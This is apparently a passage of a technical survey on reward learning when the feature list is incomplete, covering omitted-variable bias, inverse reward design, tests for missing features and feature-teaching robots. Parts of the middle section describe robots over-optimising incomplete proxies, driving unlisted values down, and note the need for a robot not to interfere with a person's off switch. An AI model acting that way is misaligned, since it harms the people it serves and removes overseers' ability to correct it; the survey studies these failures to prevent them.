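At the first site, the person takes route A. Route C is 2 minutes faster and crosses 1 unit of grass, so the learner infers a penalty of at least 2 minutes per unit of grass. In fact, the person accepted 2 extra minutes to avoid penalties of 0.5 for the grass and 2 for the playground.

The robot then moves to a site with no playground, where one route has the features (4.5, 1) and another has (6, 0). If the learned penalty for grass is 2 or more, the first route's total penalty is at least 6.5 and the second's is 6, so the robot takes the second. Under the true penalties, the totals are 5 and 6, so the robot's choice is worse by 1.

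The range of weights that fit a careful person's choices would include the true weights if the feature list were complete. Here a feature is missing, so the range excludes them, and more demonstrations at the same site would not change that. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss over the range, but that would not help either, because all the weights in the range give the slower route a higher reward.

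### The same bias in regression

Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. Suppose an outcome equals a·x + b·z plus noise, but an analyst fits it using only x. If z tends to rise by δ for each unit of x, the fitted coefficient on x tends towards a + bδ instead of a. With several listed features, each feature's δ is its coefficient when the analyst regresses z on all of them together.

For example, suppose the person at the first site rates all four routes by their true rewards, −6, −7, −6.5 and −8. Regressing the playground (1 if a route passes it, 0 if not) on minutes and grass gives slopes of −0.26 and 0.04. The playground's true weight is −2, so the learned weights are

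minutes: −1 + (−2)(−0.26) ≈ −0.48
grass: −0.5 + (−2)(0.04) ≈ −0.57.

A unit of grass now seems as bad as about 1.2 extra minutes, instead of 0.5. Most of the error is in the weight on minutes, because the only route that avoids the playground is also the slowest. The penalty on grass is nearly right, so a designer who checked only that weight could miss the problem.

Learning from choices has the same problem. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and the learner observes unlimited trips. With a complete feature list, maximum entropy would recover the weights exactly. Without the playground feature, it returns about −0.16 per minute and −0.45 per unit of grass, which makes a unit of grass as bad as 2.8 minutes. The fitted model also predicts route D on 18% of trips, but the person takes it on 6%.

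*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that an analyst can bound this bias in a wide range of causal models by judging the most that the omitted variables could explain. A reward designer would need to make a similar judgement about any features missing from the list.

### Mistaking hidden information for poor decisions

The learner can also attribute the effect of a missing feature to the demonstrator's incompetence. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose badly a quarter of the time.

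The effect was tested by hiding measurements from the learner. One dataset contained 500 simulated courses of treatment for brain cancer, in which each month's decision was whether to give chemotherapy. Another contained real intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure, whose clinicians chose each hour between fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The table shows how often standard IRL predicted the recorded action.

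| Data | What the learner saw | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cancer treatment | All measurements except the weakest predictor | 93.7% |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Time only | 87.9% |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2% |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% |
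| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% |

Representing the reward with a flexible neural network did not make up for the missing measurements. In a simulated navigation task, a hidden variable determined whether the expert turned left or right at one point. Standard IRL predicted only 67.9% of actions in that region, but almost every action elsewhere. These figures measure prediction, not whether the reward is correct, and nobody knows the clinicians' true reward.

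### When the learner trusts its signs

At the second site only D avoids the playground, so the person takes D, for a total penalty of 6. Suppose the learner uses Syed and Schapire's game and assumes, correctly, that minutes and grass are both bad. Route C is better than D by 1 on each of these features, so the learner takes C, which is predicted to outperform the person's route. C's advantage on the two features reduces the penalty by 1.5, but passing the playground adds 2. The learner's total is therefore 6.5, worse than the person's 6, because the person took the playground into account and the learner did not.

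A learner that only matched feature expectations would have copied D, but the weights that explain D reward both long trips and grass. If the playground then closed, those weights would keep the robot on D (cost 6), while weights with the known signs would lead it to C (cost 4.5). Knowing the signs therefore helps on the new map but hurts on the original one.

Maximum entropy with the same sign constraint produces a different error. Route D takes longer and crosses more grass than the average of the four routes. The gradient therefore pushes both weights towards positive values, but the constraint stops them at zero. The learned weights therefore imply that the person cares about neither time nor grass.

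Skalse and Abate count a learner's model of the demonstrator as robust to error only if the learner never observes behaviour the model rules out. With the signs fixed, a demonstrator who consistently chooses D violates this condition, and the true reward is also outside the permitted set.

### Experiments that withheld a feature

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) deliberately removed features from a learner. They paired a real robot arm with 500 simulated people whose rewards depended on the distance to a bowl, the distance to a ball and the height above a table. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two trajectories was better. The learner assumed a linear reward.

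With all three features, this learner did better than a neural network that started without any. When Mehta and Losey removed one feature, the learner's performance declined as it received more answers, and the network overtook it. They explain that the learner treated every answer as information about the two remaining features.

Another experiment used demonstrations and physical corrections on three tasks. The linear learner knew the distance to the goal but not the task's other feature, such as how upright the robot held a cup. After 20 inputs, it did significantly worse than the neural network on the cup and laptop tasks, but not on the table task (p = 0.074). With both features, it did better than the network on the cup task and about equally well on the others. Both experiments used simulated people. Those in the first made some random errors, but their rewards were exactly linear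 in the three features, which real preferences may not be.

More recent driving experiments give weaker evidence. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated a 256-episode learning procedure with one of three preference features removed. Without the acceleration feature, the car's typical acceleration, averaged over nine scenarios, rose 28%, from 0.561 to 0.719 m/s². Removing the motion-sickness feature led to two crossings of the sickness threshold in 12 test episodes, compared with one for the full model and none without the acceleration feature, despite the higher acceleration. Counts this small are weak evidence about which feature list is better.

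Designers can sometimes keep an outside influence from distorting the weights. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) learned from pairs of people who drove next to each other. A planner normally has to predict where the other vehicle will go, and prediction errors could make a driver seem to have odd preferences. The researchers therefore fitted the weights using features computed from the other vehicle's recorded path. They used maximum entropy with non-negative weights, and the resulting model gave the drivers' choices about four times the probability they would have by chance.

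The researchers still changed several weights by hand before using them. Each training example covered only three seconds of driving, so the fitted weights could not reflect problems that build up over a run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place.

### Why optimising harder makes matters worse

An incomplete list of features can do harm even when the weights on the listed ones are right. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about L attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any attribute raises the person's utility, and more of any of the J attributes raises the robot's objective, called the proxy.

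Because resources are limited, the feasible states satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so the robot can't increase everything at once. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its maximum. If the proxy has no maximum, it grows without limit.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the robot's optimization of the proxy converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes, and score higher on the proxy.

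A recommendation system illustrates the model. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the robot raises these two together and lowers the others together, utility first rises to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). The proxy can still increase, so the robot continues to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is only 14.1.

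The loss in this example is limited because negative values would use up resources too. The second theorem shows that the loss has no limit if the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is bounded for every utility level u, and an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, whatever weights the proxy gives the mentioned attributes. If the set is unbounded for some u, there is a proxy that the robot can optimise while utility keeps returning to at least u.

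The set is bounded if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs can bound the set, but a missing feature alone does not. If utility is s₁ + s₂ and the only limit is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, a robot that maximises s₁ and ignores s₂ still leaves the person with a utility of 10. For the linear rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, whether the theorem applies therefore depends on how the environment limits the robot's choices.

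A small error in one weight can also have a large effect under optimisation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that must pass through an intermediate goal to reach the final one. If the learned reward function rewards the intermediate goal even slightly, the agent may stay there indefinitely. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward.

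Testing the reward on held-out data may not reveal such errors. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that predict people's preferences well but lead to poor behaviour once an agent optimises them. Optimisation takes the agent into situations unlike those in the data. One possible cause is that the learner doesn't observe a feature that affects the true reward.

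### What the remedies require

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among several works on limiting how hard a system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own remedies change what the robot may do or let the person change the proxy.

One remedy is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy equals the person's utility with those values filled in, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. But this requires the robot to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. In the recommendation example, it also could not improve anything, because keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for more revenue or engagement.

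Another remedy is to give the person a chance, at regular intervals, to replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the robot could greatly reduce an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient: it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for included ones.

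The person should then list the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from an attribute divided by the extra resources it uses. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the original proxy is the right starting point. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, so the person should stop the robot. To follow this rule, the person must know how much every attribute, including the unlisted ones, matters at each point. The robot must also move slowly enough for the person to react and must not interfere with the switch.

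Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state if utility has no increasing returns and the feasible set is convex. The person repeatedly lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one for the other while holding the rest fixed. The robot must therefore not change unlisted attributes, and the person must know all the sensitivities.

### Inverse reward design

A designer usually writes a reward with particular environments in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this fact to decide how far to trust each weight. They treat the designer's weights w̃ as evidence about the true weights w*, and assume that the designer probably chose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that optimises w̃ there. The probability of the designer's choice is then

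P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w*.

The exact calculation requires comparing the designer's reward with every other reward the designer might have written and solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either with a random sample of rewards or with maximum entropy IRL. The second method treats φ̃ as the average of β imaginary demonstrations in the training environment.

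Suppose the delivery robot's designer does list the playground, but tests the robot only on the four routes with no playground nearby. The designer writes weights of −1 for minutes, −0.5 for grass and 0 for the playground. Any other playground weight would have produced the same behaviour in the test, so the method cannot infer the correct one. For simplicity, this example assumes that the correct playground weight lies between −2 and 2 and that the other two weights are correct as written.

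At a new site, only route C passes the playground. A robot that uses the designer's weights as given takes C, and so does one that averages over the possible weights, because the average playground weight is 0. The method therefore chooses the route whose lowest possible reward is highest. C's reward could be as low as −6.5, while B's is −5, so the robot takes B. If the true playground weight is −2, B's reward is 1.5 higher than C's.

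The worst-case rule needs a reference point, because otherwise its choice depends on how the designer codes the feature. If the designer had instead given the feature a value of 1 for routes that avoid the playground and 0 for routes that pass it, the uncertainty would apply to A, B and D. Their worst-case costs would rise by 2, and the robot would choose C. Subtracting the training environment's average feature values from each route's values removes this dependence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and this one worked best in their preliminary tests.

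They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it once for a whole trajectory. The robot works with a limited sample of possible weights, and the sample may not include a set that gives every kind of terrain a low reward.

### The lava experiment

The experiment tested the method on simulated maps where a robot had to reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map contained 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

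In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the feature's weight was untested. In another, two sensors gave matching readings on all the training terrain, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. When the sensors conflicted, it went to a target that both identified.

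The harder versions of the experiment had no lava feature. Each kind of terrain produced its own pattern in 50 raw measurements, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples each of dirt, grass and target. Since lava produced a different pattern, its value varied across the possible rewards, and the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as it did with a lava feature. The designer therefore doesn't have to name a danger in advance, as long as the danger changes something the robot measures.

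In the last version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on its output. Both robots did worse. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which hurt the literal robot's performance. The cautious robot had to infer the possible rewards from terrain that was already classified, which was harder.

The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If passing the playground earned a reward of 2 instead of a penalty of 2, C's total penalty would be only 2.5, but the cautious robot would still take B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases. They tested only simulated designers, whose errors may be simpler than those of real people.

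Caution works only if the possible rewards include a reasonable approximation of the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the method to fail if the features are the red, green and blue values of each cell, because a weighted sum of colours is unlikely to describe which terrain is good. Similarly, if a robot records only minutes and grass, every set of weights gives C the same reward whether or not it passes a playground, so the cautious robot has no reason to avoid the playground.

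## Detecting that a feature is missing

Before a robot can account for something its features don't measure, it has to detect that its list of features is incomplete. Merker and colleagues' variance test can't detect this because it examines only features already on the list.

### Why matching the features proves nothing

Comparing a maximum entropy model's feature averages with the demonstrator's will not reveal a missing feature. Without a regularization penalty, training ends only when the averages of the listed features match, whatever the list omits.

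The person in the earlier example has true costs of 1 per minute, 0.5 per unit of grass and 2 for passing the playground, and is now at the site where only route A avoids the playground. The table compares this person's long-run choices, under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, with the predictions of a maximum entropy model that has no playground feature.

| Quantity | Person | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
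| Average minutes | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| Average grass | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Trips by A | 47% | 38% |
| Trips by B | 17% | 10% |
| Trips by C | 29% | 33% |
| Trips by D | 6% | 18% |
| Trips past the playground | 53% | 62% |

The errors appear only in quantities that the fit did not use. Over 100 trips, the gap between predicted and observed use of route D would be about three standard deviations. Someone who thought to count trips past the playground would also find a gap.

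A longer feature list can hide even these errors. Suppose the designer adds an irrelevant feature, a flight of stairs on route D. With four routes, three features are enough to reproduce the person's choices exactly, on new trips as well as old ones. The model fails only when the playground is somewhere else. At the second site, where D is the only route that avoids the playground, the person takes D on 47% of trips, but the model still predicts 6%. Held-out behaviour is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from a different place.

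### Confidence in the feature list

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, base a test on the fit to individual choices. They write the reward as a cost, θ·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the list of feature totals for trajectory x. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a demonstration is then

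P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)).

Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot keep a probability for every combination of θ and β, and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each demonstration. They fix the length of θ at 1, so that β measures how well a given θ explains what the person did. If the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every θ, the robot concludes that no reward in the feature span explains the input.

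At the second site, a careful person takes D. The table gives the probability of that choice under four sets of reward weights.

| Weights on minutes and grass | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| (0, −1) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

D is worse than average on both features, so every cost with non-negative weights fits best at β = 0, where each route has a probability of 1/4. The robot can therefore tell that something is wrong.

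The last row drops the sign assumption. If the person might like both delay and grass, choosing D looks sensible, and its probability approaches 1 as β grows. The robot is then highly confident in a false reward and doesn't detect the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues allowed only non-negative weights in their experiments with demonstrations because of the features and planner they used, though they say the method doesn't require this. The route example suggests that the restriction can matter a great deal for detection.

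The threshold ε also needs calibration, because the value of β depends on the units of the features. If the designer halves every unit, the feature totals double and the fitted β halves. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting ε with a few simulated trajectories.

A robot with low confidence can stop and ask the person for clarification, or it can ignore the input. A planner that averages over the joint belief ignores the input automatically, because at β = 0 every θ makes the input equally likely and the belief about θ does not change. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives a reason to prefer a low β when unsure. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A low β remains a good choice even if the person is optimal.

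### Demonstrations on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a seven-joint robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency of motion, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The exact calculation was intractable, so they compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled trajectories and considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

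| Instruction to the person | Relevant feature listed? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High β on the right weights for 10 of 12 people | Right weights, with β near 1 |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for all weights | More probability on the lowest β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β on avoiding the laptop for some people, low β for others | Low β, slightly higher for avoiding the laptop |
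| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Right weights, with fairly high β |

In the first case, the best demonstrations reached a β of 100, but two people came too close to the laptop, which lowered the combined β to about 1.

The third case produced a miss because some people's paths avoided the laptop as well as their own bodies, so the laptop feature, which was listed, explained them. The fourth case came close to a false alarm. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point of the path, so the ideal demonstration pushed the cup down at once and then slid it along just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like poor performance on the feature they were trying to demonstrate.

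### Corrections by hand

People also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. The robot deforms its planned path x_R in the direction of the push u, which gives a new path x_D, and assumes that the person wants a better path but also wants to save effort:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β(θ·Φ(x_D) + λ‖u‖²)).

Here λ sets the cost of effort. Updating θ and β together would take too long during a task, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β first. They find the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. With u* fixed, the log-likelihood of β is (k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) plus a constant, where k is the number of dimensions in a push. Setting its derivative to zero gives

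β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

For example, suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and the person twists its hand to level the cup. The twist also lowers the arm a little, which a gentle downward push would have done with far less effort. If k = 7, λ = 1, and the squared effort is 8 for the twist and 1 for the gentlest push that lowers the arm by the same amount, β̂ is 0.5. If the person had instead pushed down with a squared effort of 1.5, β̂ would have been 7.

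The robot then changes its weights by

θ ← θ − αq(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)),

where α is the step size and q is the estimated probability that the listed features explain the push. At q = 1, this is the ordinary update, and at q = 0 the robot learns nothing. Estimating q requires a set of earlier pushes for which the researchers know whether the robot had the relevant feature.

Twelve more people supplied these pushes. Each tried to change the cup's angle or its distance from the table or from the person, while the robot recorded the push without learning. The researchers later varied which features the robot was assumed to know. Estimates of β were significantly higher when those features included the one the person was trying to change (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when they did not. The estimates for pushes aimed at a known feature varied widely, so some clumsy pushes presumably had low estimates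 too. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, which would mislead a learner with a fixed β.

In the user study, 12 participants corrected a robot that learned as it moved. The robot carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and it had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, the feature totals of the robot's path were significantly closer to those of the ideal path with an estimated β than with a fixed one (p = 0.001), and the weights fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. That is understandable, because ignoring a correction does not teach the robot what the participant wanted.

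*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) uses the estimate as a trigger. If β̂ is at least ε, the robot updates its weights as usual. Otherwise, it asks the person to teach a new feature, adds that feature with a weight of zero, and then uses the original push to update the weight. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) keeps this rule. Both papers take the detection step from the 2020 work, so their results on feature learning don't show how often the trigger fires at the right time.

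### Low confidence in every known goal

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, estimate a separate β for each task a robot knows. Their robot helps a person who steers it by remote control, and each known task has its own cost function. For each task, they compute the person's extra cost so far: the cost already incurred, plus that of the cheapest way to finish, minus that of the cheapest path from the start. After t time steps with k-dimensional actions,

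β̂ = tk / (2 × extra cost).

Including the time t matters because small steering errors add up. If both t and the extra cost double, β̂ stays the same, so a long task doesn't get a low β̂ merely by being long. If β̂ is below ε for every known task, the robot infers that the person is doing something new.

A robot that only compares the probabilities of known tasks can fail to detect that the person is doing something else. Suppose a path has a probability of 0.001 if the person is heading for the green goal and 0.00001 if they are heading for the purple one. The robot would give green a 99% probability, even though the person may be heading for a red goal that isn't in its set. Zurek and colleagues observed this when a simulated arm was moving toward an unknown goal. The probability of one wrong goal soon reached almost 1, which would have given the robot full control. The confidence values,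 however, stayed low enough to leave control with the person.

Zurek and colleagues then tested the method with 11 people in simulation. For unknown tasks, it required less effort than a standard method that assumed β = 1 (p = 0.0005) and produced smaller errors (p = 0.005). For a known goal, it did about as well as the standard method. They concede that a very noisy operator pursuing a known goal could still appear to be doing something new.

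### False alarms from clumsy, divided or biased people

The value of β alone can't show whether a person makes random mistakes or the model is missing a feature. Over 20 trips, one person might take each of the four routes five times at random, while another takes route D every time to avoid the playground. With non-negative costs, the best β is zero for both people, and each record has probability (1/4)²⁰. The pattern of choices differs, because random mistakes are spread across the routes, while a missing feature can repeatedly push choices in the same direction.

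More demonstrations can therefore correct a false alarm, as they did for the distance to the table. Agreement between people also helps, because several people are unlikely to make the same random mistake. But pooling demonstrations from people who want different things can create a false alarm. If one person always takes A to avoid grass and another always takes B to save time, the best β for their combined choices is zero, although the listed features explain each person's choices perfectly. Estimating β separately for each person avoids this.

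Consistent behavior can still be systematically biased. *Human irrationality* (2021) studies simulated people who depart from rationality in various ways, such as planning only a few steps ahead. Assuming they were all Boltzmann choosers with β = 10 harmed reward inference far more than the differences between the types of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a reward at the bottom of a grid because a larger one at the top is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. It gets the reward wrong without detecting that its model of the person is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a missing feature from an error in the Boltzmann model.

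### Misses caused by related features

β can stay high if a listed feature is correlated with the missing one. At the first site, a heavy penalty on grass perfectly explains the choice of A, so β can reach the highest value the robot allows.

Fitting both sites together exposes the problem. The person takes A at one and D at the other, and the best non-negative cost is now a penalty on grass alone, with β at about 0.42. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the two choices is 0.29, barely better than the 0.25 from picking at random. Bobu and colleagues likewise recommend more, and more varied, data, so that a single wrong reward is less likely to explain all of it. They see a fundamental difficulty with richer sets of rewards, where some reward may fit almost any single demonstration.

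### Measuring how much information is missing

Benac and colleagues, who showed that hidden measurements can make doctors look incompetent, also propose a test for missing information. Their method fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data and freezes it. For each trajectory, it then finds the smallest adjustments to the reward that make the recorded actions appear nearly optimal. The average size of these adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

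The size of the adjustments in this step is informative, and it generally grew as the researchers hid more useful information. A good fit afterward means little on its own, because large enough adjustments could encode every action.

| Data | Information available to the learner | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | One hidden choice missing | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions | One hidden choice missing | 1.1 |
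| Navigation, two decisions | Two hidden choices missing | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | All but the weakest predictor | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Time and two tissue measurements | 0.91 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Time only | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 13.66 |

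The size of the adjustments can be compared meaningfully only within the same kind of data. In intensive care, adding weak predictors hardly changed it, which suggests that it depends on how useful the missing information is rather than on how many columns are missing. The adjustments can also show where the missing information matters. In the cancer simulation, when the learner saw only time, ordinary IRL predicted treatment poorly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest adjustments appeared near those months.

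This test detects different gaps than the confidence test does. It relies on the same recorded situation leading to different actions, which a single reward can't explain. If a person takes D when the playground is open and C when it is closed, the adjustments will be large. If the person always takes D, the flexible neural network representing the ordinary reward can give D a higher reward, and no adjustment is needed. The confidence test can detect the gap in this second case if the designer has fixed the signs of the weights.

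Benac and colleagues assume that the experts acted almost optimally, which avoids the problem of clumsy demonstrators. Even with all the recorded intensive care measurements, the average adjustment was 5.63. An adjustment of this size could mean either that clinicians used bedside observations that nobody recorded or that they treated similar patients differently for no good reason.

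## Asking people to teach a new feature

A robot can detect a gap in its feature list but still be unable to identify the missing feature. It could ask for more demonstrations of the whole task and train a neural network to compute the reward from raw measurements. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu and colleagues instead propose asking the person to teach only the missing feature. Their robot asks when its confidence in the listed features falls below a threshold.

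### Why teach the feature separately

A demonstration depends on which features matter to the person and how they trade them off, so the learner has to infer both at once. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may want to protect the laptop, but someone who likes curved paths could take the same route. If the person teaches the feature first, the learner only has to infer the trade-off from the demonstrations.

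Good demonstrations also rarely include states where a harmful feature is high. If a person avoids playgrounds when driving a delivery robot, the recordings contain little information about what being near one looks like. To teach the feature separately, the person can start the robot at a playground gate, where the feature is high.

Finally, a demonstration gives evidence only about the total reward of a path, whereas a lesson can rank every state along it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that their method generalised better because of these three differences. Their experiments compare complete methods, so they don't show how much each difference contributes.

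### Feature traces and training pairs

In FERL, the person teaches a new feature with feature traces. A trace starts in a state where the feature's value is high and ends in one where it is low, and the value should never rise along the way. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. The traces should cover different directions and heights, because repeating the same trace adds no new information.

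A trace doesn't require the person to give numbers, which people do unreliably. It shows only where there is more of the feature, not how good or bad the feature is. If a trace visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_n, the learner assumes that φ(s_i) ≥ φ(s_j) whenever i < j. Every pair of states then becomes a training example, so each trace gives (n+1 choose 2) examples, or 465 for a trace of 31 states.

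Each of these pairs comes from a single trace. To relate values across traces, the learner also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low value. With N traces, this adds 2 × (N choose 2) pairs of states that should have equal values. Ten traces of 31 states give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal pairs.

A neural network computes φ from the raw state. The probability that state s has more of the feature than state s' is

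P(s ≻ s') = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s'))).

Training minimises a cross-entropy loss with two parts:

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s') over the ordered pairs
− λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s') + log P(s' ≻ s)] over the equal pairs.

An ordered pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives both states the same value, and only 0.13 if the earlier state's value is higher by 2. An equal pair adds 1.39 if the values match and 2.25 if they differ by 2, before multiplying by λ. Because there are few equal pairs, Bobu and colleagues added extra copies of each one and set λ to 10 in the extended 2022 paper. Otherwise, training could produce a network that gives the starts of different traces quite different values.

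The last step rescales the network's output to a standard range, so that the reward weights reflect the features' relative importance.

Rescaling fixes the ends of the range but not the spacing of the values between them. Suppose closeness to the playground takes the values 1, 0.5 and 0 along a trace. The values 1, 0.25 and 0 have the same order and ends. A route with two steps at the middle point totals 1 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second, while a route with one step at each end totals 1 on both. A linear reward therefore treats the routes as equal only on the first scale. The order alone doesn't determine the spacing, so the learned spacing depends on the loss, the network and how long it trains.

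### From a new feature to a new reward

Once the network's output is on the feature list, the robot goes back to the correction that prompted the lesson. Suppose the delivery robot was following route C past a playground and the person moved it to route A, which avoids the playground. The change in minutes, grass and playgrounds passed is (2, −1, −1). Updating all three weights would make the robot penalise grass and playgrounds more and delay less. FERL changes only the new feature's weight after a lesson, so the weights on delay and grass stay the same. An earlier study found that people correct one feature at a time more easily.

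The 2022 paper adds a version for a robot that starts with no features. The person teaches each feature with its own traces and then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. Maximum entropy learning finds the feature weights from these demonstrations, as it would with hand-designed features.

### Tests on a robot arm

An expert who knew the algorithm taught six features to a seven-joint robot arm. The researchers collected 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the two hardest, and trained networks on random subsets of them. They compared each network's output with the true feature value in 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn height above the table and distance from a laptop. The hardest feature had high values above either of two objects and somewhat lower values between them. With ten traces, the network learned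 its general shape but not the details.

The raw state contained the positions of all the joints and objects, plus the orientation of the hand. Many of these numbers vary together, and training on all of them made two of the features much worse. The main experiments therefore used only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. An automatic rule chose the right group about 85% of the time. Learning from so few traces thus depended partly on someone knowing which measurements were relevant.

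The researchers then compared FERL with deep maximum entropy learning, which trains a neural network to produce the reward itself. In three tasks, both methods had two features and lacked a third. FERL received up to ten traces, averaging 31 states each, and the deep learner received up to ten demonstrations, averaging 61 states each. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001), and its paths scored higher on the true reward.

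When the robot started with no features, the deep learner received up to ten demonstrations for each feature in the reward, while FERL received up to ten traces and one demonstration per feature. FERL again learned more accurate rewards overall, but the deep learner did well when the reward depended only on height. The difference in the quality of the paths was significant only after the researchers excluded this easy task.

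These tests favour FERL in one respect, because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the expert set out to teach.

### What novices taught

Twelve people with technical backgrounds took part in a user study. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of handling the real one. After practising on one feature, each participant gave ten traces for each of three others: height above the table, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, with distance in front of the person counting more than distance to the side.

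The features participants taught had much lower errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). The difference from expert features was not significant (p = 0.096), but with 12 participants this is weak evidence that the two groups taught equally well. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found the mouse frustrating.

The table compares rewards built from these features with the deep learner's rewards. In the tests with novices' features, the deep learner still had an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, and an expert also provided the corrections or demonstrations that set FERL's weights.

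| Who taught the features | What they taught | FERL's reward compared with the deep learner's |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, real arm | One missing feature | More accurate |
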